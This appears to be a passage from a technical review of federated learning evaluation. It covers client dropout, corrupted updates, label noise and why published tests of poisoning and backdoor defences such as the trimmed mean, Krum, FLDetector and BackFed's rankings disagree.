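If the server waits for late clients, training slows to the speed of the slowest device. If it carries on without them, they become dropouts, and the model drifts towards the data of the fast clients. The schemes in *CodedPaddedFL and CodedSecAgg* (Schlegel, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) avoid this choice by storing disguised copies of clients' data on other devices, which can then make up for a slow one. In a simulation with 120 devices, one scheme reached 95% accuracy on MNIST 18 times as fast as ordinary federated learning. The drawback is that data leave the device, even if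 nobody else can read them.

The simplest way to simulate dropout is to make each client fail with a fixed probability. *AuditFL* (2026), which describes a blockchain-based system for open federated learning, raises the failure rate from 0% to 50% among 50 clients. It compares clients that send nothing, clients whose updates fail a validity check, and clients whose updates the server can't retrieve. The share of updates included in the model fell similarly in all three cases, because a server that recognises a failure leaves the client out, just as if the client had dropped out.

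FedScale replays recorded behaviour instead of rolling dice. Lai, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *FedScale*, combined three sets of records. One contains the speeds at which different phone models train and run neural networks. Another contains the network speeds of more than 100,000 phones. The third is a week-long log of 136,000 users' phones, with 180 million entries for events such as charging and screen locks. The simulator treats a phone as available while it is charging, and works out how long a chosen client needs for the round:

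$$t = n \cdot c + \frac{m}{b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples the client processes, $c$ is the time per example, $m$ is the amount of data it transfers and $b$ is its bandwidth. If $t$ is longer than the time left in the charging period, the simulator stops the client and the server gets no update from it. Suppose a phone processes 640 examples at 0.1 seconds each and then spends 20 seconds on transfers. It needs 84 seconds, so if its owner unplugs it after 80, the update is lost. A phone that computes ten times as fast would have finished in under half a minute. A virtual clock tracks these times, so the simulation takes only seconds per round.

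To limit the delay from stragglers, FedScale's server invites 130 clients by default and uses the first 100 updates that arrive. Computing and network speeds differ between phones by a factor of ten or more, so the same kinds of phone will often be left out.

The number of available phones in the log rises and falls over the day. A typical charging period lasts only minutes, about as long as a training round, so clients often leave in the middle of their work. Lai and colleagues trained an image classifier on Flickr photos, divided among clients by photographer, and accuracy was lower with the recorded traces of failures and availability than without them. They plot accuracy but don't give a number for the difference. With the traces switched off, FedScale's results were close to those of other frameworks, which suggests that the traces caused the difference. A benchmark that leaves them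 out therefore probably overstates accuracy, though this experiment covers only one task.

### Why random dropout is too mild

Real phones often drop out in groups. People in one time zone go to bed at similar times, cheap phones miss the same deadlines, and a power cut affects a whole district. If these groups also have distinctive data, their absence changes what the model can learn.

Suppose 1,000 phones in five regions, 200 in each, train a model to recognise five crops. Each phone has 100 photos. In the first four regions, every phone has 25 photos each of wheat, maize, potatoes and beans. In the fifth region, farmers grow only rice.

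| | All phones take part | 200 phones drop out at random | The fifth region drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones left | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Wheat photos (same for maize, potatoes and beans) | 20% | About 20% | 25% |
| Rice photos | 20% | About 20% | 0% |

Both failures remove 20% of the clients. The random failure changes the share of rice in the training data by only about one percentage point and has little effect on the model, while the regional failure removes all the rice. If the model recognises 90% of examples of the crops it was trained on, its accuracy across all five crops is 90% after the random failure and 72% after the regional one. A benchmark that specifies only "20% dropout" doesn't distinguish between the two.

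Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Robust Synchronisation for Federated Learning in The Face of Correlated Device Failure*, compared independent and correlated device failures using a log of 1,000 devices. More than 60% were available less than half the time, and 213 were available less than 5% of the time. In a first test with ten clients and CIFAR-10, clients failed either independently or together if their recorded absences were correlated above a chosen threshold. Independent failures gradually reduced the number of clients, while correlated failures removed groups of classes together. With correlated failures, all ten clients stayed at a threshold of 0.8, six at 0.7, one at 0.5, and none at 0.4.

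The accuracy figures from this test are misleading, however, because Behfar and Mortier leave missing classes out of the score. When each client held one class, the reported accuracy rose from 73.5% with all ten clients present to 78.3% with seven failed at random. If the seven missing classes counted as errors, the second figure would be about 23.5%. The accuracy for each surviving class stays the same whichever other clients fail, which suggests that the failures affected the evaluation, which ran on the clients, and not the training.

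Behfar and Mortier's main experiments simulate up to thousands of clients and inject faults into the network. Each link delays data by 20 milliseconds and loses 5% of packets. A client whose delay exceeds 100 milliseconds counts as failed, and neighbours that tend to fail with it may count as failed too. Their own selection method favours dependable clients that are unlikely to fail together, and is designed to cover every class. It generally achieved higher accuracy than choosing clients at random. But 100 milliseconds is a severe limit for phones, since a phone with a delay of 150 milliseconds could still take part in a round that lasts several minutes.

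Favouring dependable clients can also bias the model. *Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous and Correlated Client Availability* proves that correlated absence can slow convergence, and describes a trade-off between training quickly and keeping the model unbiased. Garg, Sanyal and colleagues (2025), in *Client Availability in Federated Learning*, add that existing selection methods rate clients by their past usefulness, and these ratings go out of date while a client is away.

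Even replayed traces don't fully solve the problem. FedScale's phone logs and its Flickr photos come from different people, so the simulation can't show whether the phones that drop out at noon hold a particular kind of picture. It also leaves out phones with 2 GB of memory or less, whose owners may differ from other users. *FS-Real* (2023), another simulator of varied devices, randomly reassigns devices to clients every round. This imitates changing signal strength and processor load, but no user keeps a slow phone for the whole run, so one group's data can't be persistently lost. Few datasets record both a person's data and how that person's device behaves, and privacy is an obvious reason. Until someone publishes one, a benchmark can at least set the correlation between the two by hand, as in the crop example, and report results at several strengths.

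### Corrupted updates

A corrupted update does more harm than a missing one if the server does not detect it. Researchers mostly simulate this kind of failure with formulas borrowed from attacks. *Don't Reach for the Stars* (2025) and *Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) both describe "malfunctioning clients" that add random noise to every parameter or multiply the update by a negative number. *Beyond Parameter Space* also has clients return randomly initialised weights, as if the data pipeline had broken and no training had happened. The crude attacks in FedSecurity and Blades simulate the same kinds of failure.

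These formulas are poor imitations of faulty hardware. A programmer might get a sign wrong, but a failing memory chip is more likely to flip a single bit than to reverse the sign of millions of numbers. If a parameter change of 0.01 is stored in the usual 32-bit format, flipping the lowest bit alters it by about one part in ten million, which doesn't matter. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into about $3.4 \times 10^{36}$. Even after averaging over 100 clients, that one parameter would ruin the model.

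Such a fault is catastrophic for plain FedAvg but easy to catch. A median would ignore the huge value, and a simple range check would reject the update before aggregation. Random noise on every parameter is a different test, because each number may look normal on its own. Good results against noise therefore aren't necessarily informative about hardware faults, and a range check may be enough for the worst memory faults. Software bugs that produce plausible but wrong updates, such as a bug that inverts images, are harder to catch. Published experiments that inject realistic hardware faults into federated training seem to be rare, so it is unclear how often the computationally heavy defences would be needed.

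### Wrong labels and broken sensors

Clients with wrong labels train as instructed, and their updates can look ordinary. When the data are all in one place, a neural network usually learns the correct labels first and memorises the wrong ones later, so some methods use the early phase to spot mislabelled examples. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *FNBench* that this early phase could disappear when some clients had many more wrong labels than others.

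*FedNoisy* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark with 20 basic settings, which combine clean labels or one of four kinds of label noise with one of four ways of dividing the data. Its baseline is FedAvg with ten clients on CIFAR-10. The table gives the baseline's accuracy in percent for three of the four divisions.

| Labels | IID data | Three classes per client | Dirichlet split, α = 0.1 |
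|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 90.8 | 73.1 | 78.7 |
| 40% wrong, spread over all other classes | 65.1 | 33.0 | 30.4 |
| 40% wrong, each class mistaken for one other class | 57.9 | 44.1 | 42.0 |
| 30–50% wrong depending on the client, spread over the client's own classes | 65.5 | 17.3 | 26.1 |

Spreading 40% wrong labels over the other classes lowers accuracy by 26 percentage points with IID data and by 40 with three classes per client. In the last row, a client confuses only the classes it has, just as a dentist may mix up two dental diseases but won't diagnose lung cancer. This is the most realistic of the three kinds of noise, and with three classes per client, accuracy is not far above the 10% the model would get by guessing.

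Which kind of label noise is harder also depends on how the data are split among clients, so it can't be judged from IID data alone. Mislabelling each class as one other class does more harm than spreading the errors across classes if the data are IID, but less if clients have different classes. A method's performance can vary between datasets too. Liang, Zeng and colleagues found that FedNoRo, a method designed for federated label noise, was among the most accurate on a set of mislabelled clothing photos but did worse than the plain baseline on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

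FNBench compares 18 methods, including the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median, on data with wrong labels. It has 100 clients, ten of which take part in each round. When the errors are artificial, the share of wrong labels usually rises evenly from zero for the first client to 40% or 80% for the last. FNBench also uses data labeled by paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where about 40% of the labels are wrong, and clothing photos labeled from the text of shopping websites, where about 39% of the labels are wrong.

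Defences against attackers rarely beat plain FedAvg. Krum and the trimmed mean scored below it in all 24 artificial settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the median beat it in only five. In one CIFAR-10 setting, FedAvg had an F1 score (which combines missed examples and false alarms) of 62.7%, compared with 59.7% for the trimmed mean and 27.6% for Krum. FedELC, which tries to correct the labels during training, reached 71.6%.

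Jiang and colleagues attribute Krum's poor results to the way it keeps one client's model and discards what the others have learned. Krum's threat model also doesn't match these settings, because almost every client has some wrong labels and clients don't divide clearly into good and bad. However, none of the 24 settings has clean labels, and Krum does poorly on non-IID data even without label noise, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its deficit comes from the noise.

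Neither benchmark simulates a broken sensor, which spoils the input but leaves the label correct. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) simulates one by adding random noise, about as strong as the normal variation in the data, to the training inputs of 30% of the clients. A scratched lens or a stuck thermometer would instead repeat the same distortion every time, and a model may learn to rely on a constant distortion, which it can't do with random noise.

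### Failures and attacks together

Most experiments test either failures or attacks, but not both. Passing the two kinds of test separately isn't enough, because the usual remedy for one problem can make the other worse.

Consider a server that refuses to wait. It invites 130 clients, of which 26 are malicious, and uses the first 100 updates, as FedScale does. The malicious share is 20% at the start. But an attacker who skips the training can answer immediately, so all 26 malicious updates may be among the first 100, and the share rises to 26%. A trimmed mean that drops 20% from each end no longer removes enough. (Not every attacker is fast. Chen and colleagues note that one who needs to see the honest updates first has to wait for the slowest of them.)

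Waiting for slow clients causes a different problem, because their updates are based on an old model. Suppose the best value of a parameter is 10, training starts at 0, and each honest update moves the parameter half of the remaining distance. The model goes from 0 to 5, 7.5 and 8.75, and the next honest update is about 0.6. A slow client that downloaded the first model now returns an update of 5, eight times as large as the current ones. A filter for outliers would discard this honest update as an attack. If the server loosens the filter enough to accept it, the filter will also accept an update of 5 from an attacker.

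Park, Han and colleagues (2021) found that no existing scheme handled stragglers and adversaries together, so they designed *Sageflow* for this situation. Sageflow groups late models by how late they are and gives older groups less weight. In the example, the update of 5 would be compared only with others that started from the same old model, and would look normal. Within each group, the server filters out models whose predictions are too uncertain and gives more weight to models with smaller errors. The server needs some data of its own to measure uncertainty and error, as in FLTrust. Having this data means it doesn't have to rely on an honest majority in every group, which would be risky because a group of late clients may be very small.

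Park and colleagues report that Sageflow outperformed various methods for stragglers and for adversaries. This is evidence that handling the two together can help, but it comes from the method's developers. They also tuned the limit on uncertainty to the attack, using 1 against data and model poisoning and 2 against backdoors in the tests with adversaries alone. A real server wouldn't know which attack to expect.

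*Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (2021) describes FedBuff, in which the server collects updates in a buffer and combines them once enough have arrived. FedBuff handles stragglers and works with secure aggregation, but a server that uses both can't inspect individual updates for signs of an attack.

Other tests cover both failures and attacks but don't isolate how the two interact. Lai and colleagues had clients in FedScale flip their labels, and clipped the updates as a defence. Accuracy fell sharply, whereas earlier work on artificial datasets had found that clipping did little harm. The experiment doesn't show whether the real data or the behaviour of the devices caused the difference. TFLlib runs attacks alongside unreliable devices, but without a defence that could misclassify a slow client as malicious. The energy-based paper tests noisy clients and malicious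 clients in separate sets of experiments.

Four runs of the same defence would measure the interaction between late clients and attackers: one with neither, one with only late clients, one with only attackers, and one with both. If late clients alone lower accuracy by 3 points, attackers alone by 5, and both together by 20, then the interaction accounts for 12 of those points, which separate tests would have missed.

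## Why do evaluations of the same defence disagree?

Published tests of the same defence can give opposite results. FLDetector, for example, predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose actual updates differ too much from the prediction. Khan and colleagues found that it caught every malicious client on MNIST and none on FEMNIST. Dao and colleagues found that it caught 20% of malicious clients on CIFAR-10.

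Evaluations of the same defence can disagree even if neither contains a mistake. Khan and colleagues used an untargeted attack and had all clients take part in every round, while Dao and colleagues used backdoors and picked ten of 100 clients at random each round. With that sampling, a client's last update was about ten rounds old on average, which gives FLDetector little basis for predicting the next one.

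### What fifty defence papers tested

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences, all from leading venues, and identified six weaknesses in how researchers test them.

| Choice of test | Share of papers | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST as the dataset | About 30% | The task is so easy that attacks do little harm |
| IID data | About 50% | Honest updates are similar, so malicious ones stand out |
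| FedSGD for training | About 40% | Training is slow, which gives the attacker more rounds |
| Cross-device setting included | 24% | Some defences can't work with clients that rarely take part |
| Only simple attacks, such as random noise or label flipping | About 40% | The defence never meets a capable opponent |
| Separate results for each client | 4% | An average can hide clients for whom the model fails |

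According to the abstract, about 30% of the papers used MNIST alone. The claim in the detailed account is weaker, that MNIST made up 30%. Only 20% of the papers used FEMNIST, and the datasets in the survey were all for classifying images.

These weaknesses bias results in different directions. MNIST, IID data and simple attacks make a defence look stronger than it is, but FedSGD makes the attack look stronger, as does a small experiment with 20% malicious clients if the real system would have millions of phones. A reader therefore can't correct for the weaknesses by trusting every published defence a little less.

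The survey also can't show how many of the 50 papers reached a wrong conclusion, because a defence tested only on MNIST might work well elsewhere. To see how much the choices matter, Khan and colleagues tested three defences themselves: the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover, which repairs a model after an attack.

### The trimmed mean

Their main attack, Fang and colleagues' Stat-Opt, pushes each parameter against the direction in which the honest clients would move it. With FedAvg and 20% malicious clients, a model protected by the trimmed mean lost less than 1% accuracy on MNIST but as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. Researchers who tested only on MNIST could have concluded that the trimmed mean stops the attack.

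The way researchers divide the data matters almost as much. Khan and colleagues compared two common methods, the Dirichlet split and one introduced by Fang and colleagues, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The Fang method sorts clients into groups and gives each group a larger share of one class. With ten classes, a share of 0.1 makes the data IID, and a share of 0.9 makes the groups very different.

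| Division of the data | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under Stat-Opt |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped, share 0.1 | 89% | 84% |
| Grouped, share 0.9 | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 88% | 80% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 86% | 59% |

Two papers could both report a test of the trimmed mean on strongly non-IID Fashion-MNIST, with the same attack and the same number of attackers. In one, the attack would cost 9 percentage points, and in the other 27. The difference probably arises because clients in the same group have nearly identical data, so their honest updates stay close together. A Dirichlet split makes every client different, which scatters the honest updates and gives malicious ones more room to hide. (A share of 0.9 and an α of 0.1 aren't equivalent amounts of heterogeneity, so the table doesn't show that one method is always harder.)

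The choice of attack also affects the result. In the hardest of these settings, Khan and colleagues replaced Stat-Opt with Dyn-Opt, which sets its direction from the data and searches for the largest change that the aggregation rule will let through. Accuracy fell to 51% under Dyn-Opt, compared with 59% under Stat-Opt.

The effect of the training algorithm is harder to judge. FedRecover trained on MNIST with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, and the Stat-Opt attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues used FedAvg and reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the same attack lowered accuracy only to 96%. They explain that faster training leaves the attacker less time. But they also tuned FedAvg carefully, so the comparison doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect.

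Whether using FedSGD is a mistake is also debatable. A company would have no good reason to train with a slow algorithm if a faster one were safer, so FedAvg is the better choice for estimating real risk. But a researcher testing whether an aggregation rule can survive a long attack might prefer FedSGD for the same reason that Khan and colleagues advise against it.

### FLDetector and FedRecover

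Similarly, FLDetector failed on FEMNIST because honest updates vary more between real writers. When Khan and colleagues added small errors to the images or labels in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, FLDetector still caught every attacker and flagged no honest clients.

They then wrote an attack against FLDetector in which malicious clients send roughly the update that FLDetector predicts, with a small harmful change. They tested it on four datasets, with two training algorithms and four fractions of malicious clients between 5% and 20%. In 30 of the 32 settings, at least a quarter of the malicious clients escaped detection. On MNIST with FedAvg, FLDetector caught none of the malicious clients, although it had previously caught all of them.

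When 20% of clients were malicious, the defence also removed many honest clients under FedSGD: 45% of them on MNIST and 62% on Fashion-MNIST. Under FedAvg, it removed only 1% and 6%. A paper that reported only how many attackers went undetected would miss this difference, even though removing more than half the honest clients could do as much harm as the attack.

FedRecover depends on another defence to identify the malicious clients, then rebuilds the model without them. During training, the server stores every update and every version of the model. To save the honest clients from repeating all their work during the rebuild, it estimates most of their updates from the stored ones and collects real updates only at the start, at regular intervals and at the end.

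FedRecover worked well on the easy datasets. On MNIST, the attack lowered accuracy from 92% to 80%, and FedRecover brought it back to 91%. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 64%, and FedRecover raised it to 72.7%. But it fell short of the original accuracy by 11 percentage points on FEMNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10.

Khan and colleagues attribute FedRecover's poor performance to the harder tasks, but their experiments differed in more than the task. They trained the MNIST model for 2,000 rounds using FedSGD with 100 clients, and the FEMNIST model for 200 rounds using FedAvg with 300 clients. The choice of algorithm is unlikely to explain the poor result on FEMNIST, since they found elsewhere that FedAvg makes FedRecover more accurate. The number of rounds or how the data was divided might explain part of it.

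In one test, FedRecover also did worse than restarting training from scratch with only the honest clients. It reached about 76% accuracy with clients computing real updates in a fifth of the rounds, while restarting reached about 80% with the same number of real updates. Restarting also needs no stored history, whereas storing the updates for one MNIST run took about 200 gigabytes. Many evaluations compare a new defence with older defences, but in this case the comparison with ordinary retraining was the most informative.

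Both tests assume that the server has identified the attackers correctly. When Khan and colleagues had the server miss 30% of the malicious clients and wrongly exclude 30% of the honest ones, FedRecover reached 67%, compared with 82% for an unattacked model. FedRecover's results therefore depend partly on which detector the researchers pair it with, or on whether they assume a perfect one.

### Scale and the choice of score

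Khan and colleagues also tested plain averaging on posts from 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The server picked 50 users per round for 1,500 rounds. Stat-Opt did serious damage with 20% malicious clients but had no effect below 2%. A defence tested here with fewer than 2% malicious clients could get credit for stopping an attack that would have failed anyway.

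FLDetector and FedRecover were not run on this task because both need a client's earlier updates, and most users would have had none. The two defences therefore have good results for small federations and no results for large ones. A reader who sees only the published accuracy figures might not notice that these defences can't run on phones.

The same trained model can also look robust or fragile depending on the metric. On CIFAR-10, with equal numbers of examples in each class, the Stat-Opt attack lowered the accuracy of a model trained with the trimmed mean from 70.8% to 42.7%. Khan and colleagues then removed 90% of the examples from every class except one. Overall accuracy under attack was higher, at 48%, but the large class accounted for much of that score. The average accuracy across classes was only 27%.

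### When the attack happens

Backdoor research has similar problems. Dao and colleagues reviewed the experiments behind well-known backdoor attacks and found that even a basic setting such as heterogeneity varied, with the Dirichlet parameter α set to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9. The papers also used different learning rates, numbers of attackers and shares of poisoned data.

Attack schedules also varied. Some researchers let the attacker take part in a single round and scale up the malicious update. Others let one malicious client attack at fixed intervals, or all malicious clients attack repeatedly over many rounds. Dao and colleagues ran two of these schedules in BackFed, using CIFAR-10 and a backdoor with a fixed mark. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack period.

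| Aggregation rule | Repeated attack | Single round, scaled update |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100.0% |

Researchers who tested only the single-round attack would recommend the trimmed mean and warn against Krum. If they tested only the repeated attack, they would recommend Krum and report that the trimmed mean was worse than no defence.

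Dao and colleagues explain both results by the size of the updates. In the repeated attack, each poisoned update differs only slightly from an honest one, so trimming doesn't remove it. In the single-round attack, the scaled updates lie far outside the normal range, so trimming and clipping work well. But these updates are close to each other, and Krum selects updates with close neighbours, so it can accept them. The reversal didn't occur on FEMNIST, where Krum reduced the single-round attack to 0.6%.

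The schedule also explains a contradiction between two papers. DBA introduced a distributed attack, in which each malicious client uses one piece of the trigger, and found it more effective than a single fixed mark. BackFed found the opposite. With FedAvg on CIFAR-10, the distributed attack succeeded 37.8% of the time and the fixed mark 58.2%. On FEMNIST, the figures were 0.2% and 65.2%.

In the original experiments, the malicious clients all took part in the same rounds, so every piece of the trigger reached the model together. BackFed picked clients at random, so the pieces arrived at different times. When Dao and colleagues restored the original schedule, DBA became more successful and its backdoor lasted longer. Both findings can be correct, and which one matters to a company depends on whether an attacker could get all the malicious clients into the same round.

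### Settings that papers often leave out

Some experimental choices seem too minor to mention, such as whether all the malicious clients train on the same data. Dao and colleagues found that this choice strongly affected Neurotoxin, an attack that hides a backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change. Malicious clients with different data select different parameters. Together they alter more of the model, including parameters that honest clients do change, so later training erases the backdoor sooner. Most earlier work had ignored this factor.

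Another reason is that two papers that both name FedAvg as their baseline may use different versions of it, which give different amounts of influence to a client that lies about how much data it has. Several backdoor papers count every client equally, as BackFed does, instead of weighting clients by their amount of data. Suppose ten clients have 500 examples each and one of them falsely claims to have 4,500. Its update then makes up half of the weighted average but only a tenth of the unweighted one.

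The server's learning rate sets how far the model moves in response to each combined update. A high rate makes the backdoor succeed faster, but the backdoor also fades faster once the attack stops. Researchers who measure success during the attack and those who measure how long the backdoor survives could therefore disagree about which rate is safer.

BackFed fixes this rate at 0.1 for every defence that uses one. This makes the defences easier to compare, but their results still depend on the rate. Dao and colleagues themselves recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6, so the ranking at 0.1 may not apply to a server that uses a rate in that range.

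A benchmark can also favour one method by accident. MultiKrum was the best detector in BackFed, where more than 80% of the updates it rejected were malicious under every attack. But BackFed gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, and it rejected exactly that many. A real server wouldn't have this information, and the other detectors had to determine how many updates to reject without it.

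Attacks don't always succeed more often on harder datasets, either. A3FL, which computes a trigger to suit the current model, succeeded 96.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 with FedAvg but only 60.1% on FEMNIST, whose small grey images leave less room for a well-designed trigger. The edge-case attack, which uses rare but genuine inputs, did better on FEMNIST, succeeding 91.6% of the time compared with 46.6% on CIFAR-10. These results support Khan and colleagues' recommendation to test on both datasets, because each attack succeeded more often on a different one.

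### Errors in the code

Some published results also depended on faulty code. Dao and colleagues found that most backdoor attacks added the trigger at the wrong point. Programs usually normalise an image before it enters a neural network, for example by subtracting 0.5 from each pixel's brightness and dividing by 0.25. A real attacker has to change the image before this step. If the code adds the trigger afterwards by setting a pixel to 3, the original brightness would have to be 1.25, which no image file could contain because pure white is 1.

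They report a related error in A3FL's official code, which let poisoned inputs range from −2 to 2 when, they write, the valid range was 0 to 1. Correcting it made the attack significantly weaker. Some common ways of normalising CIFAR-10 give values from about −2 to 2, so whether the original range was an error depends on which normalisation the code uses.

Two other problems came from how the attacks were tested. 3DFed tested its backdoor attack, which is designed to avoid detection, against its own version of the defence DeepSight. A mistake in how this version measured distances between groups of clients made it much worse at finding malicious updates, so the attack seemed better at avoiding detection than it was. Neurotoxin used the same poisoned data for training and testing. Such a test can't distinguish a backdoor that works on new images from one that works only on memorised images.

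In the version of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Dao and colleagues conclude that errors in the official code of several attacks had inflated the reported results. They also report that several popular methods performed poorly under BackFed's standard settings. This finding combines the effects of corrected code and changed settings, so it doesn't show how much of the decline came from the errors alone.

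The attacks still worked after the code was corrected. BackFed's version of A3FL, which presumably includes the correction, succeeded 96.9% of the time on CIFAR-10. The errors may have mattered more for comparisons between attacks, where a few percentage points can determine which attack ranks strongest.

### Has the problem gone away?

Recent work is still inconsistent, even when it comes from researchers who want better evaluations. The table compares three large sets of experiments from 2025 and 2026, which are a small, non-random sample.

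| | Re-tests by Khan and colleagues (2025) | BackFed (2025) | TFLlib (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Images; Stack Overflow posts | Images; Reddit comments; tweets | Images; tables; text |
| Clients | 100 or 300; 342,477 for Stack Overflow | 100 to 660,120 | 100 |
| Clients per round | All; 50 for Stack Overflow | 10 to 100 | 10 |
| Malicious fraction | Usually 20% | 10% | 1% to 10% |
| Attacks | Untargeted | Backdoors | Both |
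| Defences | Trimmed mean, FLDetector, FedRecover | 17 | None |

Experiments with similar reported settings can differ in how many attackers take part in each round. Khan and colleagues and Dao and colleagues both used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, 20 malicious clients took part in every round. In Dao and colleagues' experiment, ten of the 100 clients were malicious and the server picked ten clients per round, so a round had one attacker on average, and about a third of the rounds had none.

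Newer projects add further variations. *BackDFL* (2026) describes a backdoor suite that also supports decentralised training, unlike any of the six suites compared earlier. It shares several attacks with BackFed, including DBA, Neurotoxin, A3FL and IBA, and the defences MultiKrum, FLAME and DeepSight, so researchers seem to be settling on a common list of backdoor methods. But BackDFL is separate software with its own selection of datasets and defences, and it includes untargeted attacks, which BackFed leaves out.

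Researchers also disagree about which triggers to use when testing backdoors. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) observe in *Beyond Corner Patches* that most tests use artificial patches in the corner of an image, or unusual patterns unlikely to occur in practice. Their attack, SABLE, instead uses natural changes that fit the content of the image. A defence that recognises patches may not work against SABLE, and a benchmark could list "backdoor" among its threats without testing any attack of this kind.

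### Where the differences come from

The best-documented cause is the number of settings researchers are free to choose. Dao and colleagues found three values of α, three attack schedules and two versions of FedAvg, which allow 18 combinations. The choice between shared and separate data for the attackers doubles that to 36, and researchers also choose the dataset, the learning rate and the fraction of malicious clients. The re-tests and BackFed show that several of these choices can change a result by tens of percentage points or reverse a ranking.

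Variety in test settings is a problem when each defence has results in only one or two settings and its competitors were tested in different ones. The variety would be useful if every defence were tested in all of them, because a defence that held up in 36 settings would be more convincing than one that held up in a single standard setting.

It is also well documented that researchers choose easy tests for their own methods. About 40% of the papers in the survey used simple attacks although stronger ones were available. Some researchers may have tried several settings and published the most flattering results, but this is an inference, because a survey of finished papers doesn't cover the experiments they left out.

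Other explanations are more innocent. Strong attacks take longer to program and run, and researchers have to reuse an older method's settings to compare a new one with it. Khan and colleagues kept their malicious fraction at 20% for this reason, and Dao and colleagues took much of their set-up from three earlier backdoor papers. Copying settings makes results consistent within one line of research but preserves the differences between lines.

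Different research communities also seem to have different aims, though this is more of an inference. The main evidence is that, as Zhang and colleagues noticed, work on untargeted attacks commonly uses FedSGD while work on backdoors commonly uses FedOpt. Someone who wants to prove a theorem about an aggregation rule has good reason to prefer simple training and full participation, while someone who studies backdoors on phones needs random client selection and many rounds. These aims would produce such a split, but habit and borrowed code could too.

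The communities also disagree about which assumptions are realistic. Dao and colleagues think that keeping clean data on the server contradicts the purpose of federated learning, whereas FLTrust and Sageflow treat it as a reasonable requirement. More careful experiments can't settle this, because the answer depends on which organisations the defence is for.

Researchers have documented faulty code for several attacks, but its total effect is unknown because nobody has repeated all the affected experiments with only the errors corrected. Incomplete or inaccurate instructions also make results hard to reproduce. Khan and colleagues couldn't match FedRecover's published accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with the learning rate its developers had reported, and had to use a rate ten times as high. Missing code also limits which methods later researchers compare. BackFed includes only methods with public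 code, so its rankings leave out any defence whose developers never released theirs.

To find out why two papers disagree, researchers would have to start from one paper's experiment and change one setting at a time until the result matched the other paper's. The work on DBA comes closest to this. Nobody has done the same for most of the other conflicting results.

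## How strong an attacker should a benchmark assume?

Tests of defences often assume that the attacker controls 20% of the clients. That is one hospital in a group of five, but 200 million phones in an app with a billion users. Some researchers think a benchmark should include only attackers who could plausibly exist, while others want it to cover the worst case. A company could conclude from the first kind of benchmark that it hardly needs a defence, and from the second that most defences would fail.

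### The case for realistic attackers

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, a study of untargeted attacks, argue for realistic assumptions about attackers. They point out that published attacks assume up to 25% malicious clients, and published defences up to 50%. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. At their estimate of $25 for a cheap phone, buying them would cost over $6 billion.

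An attacker could instead rent a network of hacked phones or hide code in a popular app, but would have to evade malware scanners and keep up with frequent changes to what the app trains. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that anyone capable of this could make money more directly, for instance through bank fraud. An insider at the company might control a double-digit percentage of the clients, but would probably control the server too, which would make any defence on the server useless.

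They therefore set much lower limits for phones. An attacker who only tampers with data might reach 0.1% of the clients, and one who takes over the training software might reach 0.01%. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not counts of real attacks, so they could be wrong by a large factor.

The attackers in the experiments were few but strong. They knew the server's aggregation rule and used new attacks, designed by Shejwalkar and colleagues, that did more damage than earlier ones. The table shows accuracy in percent with plain averaging. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

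| Task | Clients | Picked per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The data poisoners in these runs each trained on 20,000 to 50,000 mislabelled examples, while an honest FEMNIST or CIFAR-10 client had about 20 to 50 examples. On those two tasks, the damage was negligible when malicious clients had no more than 1,000 times as much data as honest ones, even if they made up 1% of the population. A simple cap on each client's data could therefore stop this kind of attack. The app can enforce the cap because a data poisoner does not alter its software.

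Attacks within the two limits lower accuracy by at most about one percentage point when the server uses norm clipping, MultiKrum or the trimmed mean. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran a test of 5,000 rounds in which 0.1% of the clients sent poisoned updates. Accuracy did not fall with MultiKrum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than 5 points with norm clipping.

They recommend clipping because it takes little more computation than averaging. MultiKrum compares every pair of updates, which requires about 12.5 million comparisons of entire models in a round of 5,000 phones.

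### Is plain averaging really safe?

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe even plain averaging as highly robust in practice, but their evidence for this is much weaker than their evidence for clipping.

One problem is the score, which is the best accuracy the model reached in any round. Against plain averaging, an attacker can send an update so large that the model never recovers. About three of FEMNIST's 34,000 clients are malicious if the attacker controls 0.01% of them. If the server picks 50 clients per round for 500 rounds, it will pick at least one of those three in about 89% of runs. In most runs, the reported accuracy is therefore probably the best the model reached before the server first picked a malicious client. A company that saved every version of the model, and had test data to find the best one, would lose only a few points of accuracy, but one that used the final version could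 be left with a useless model.

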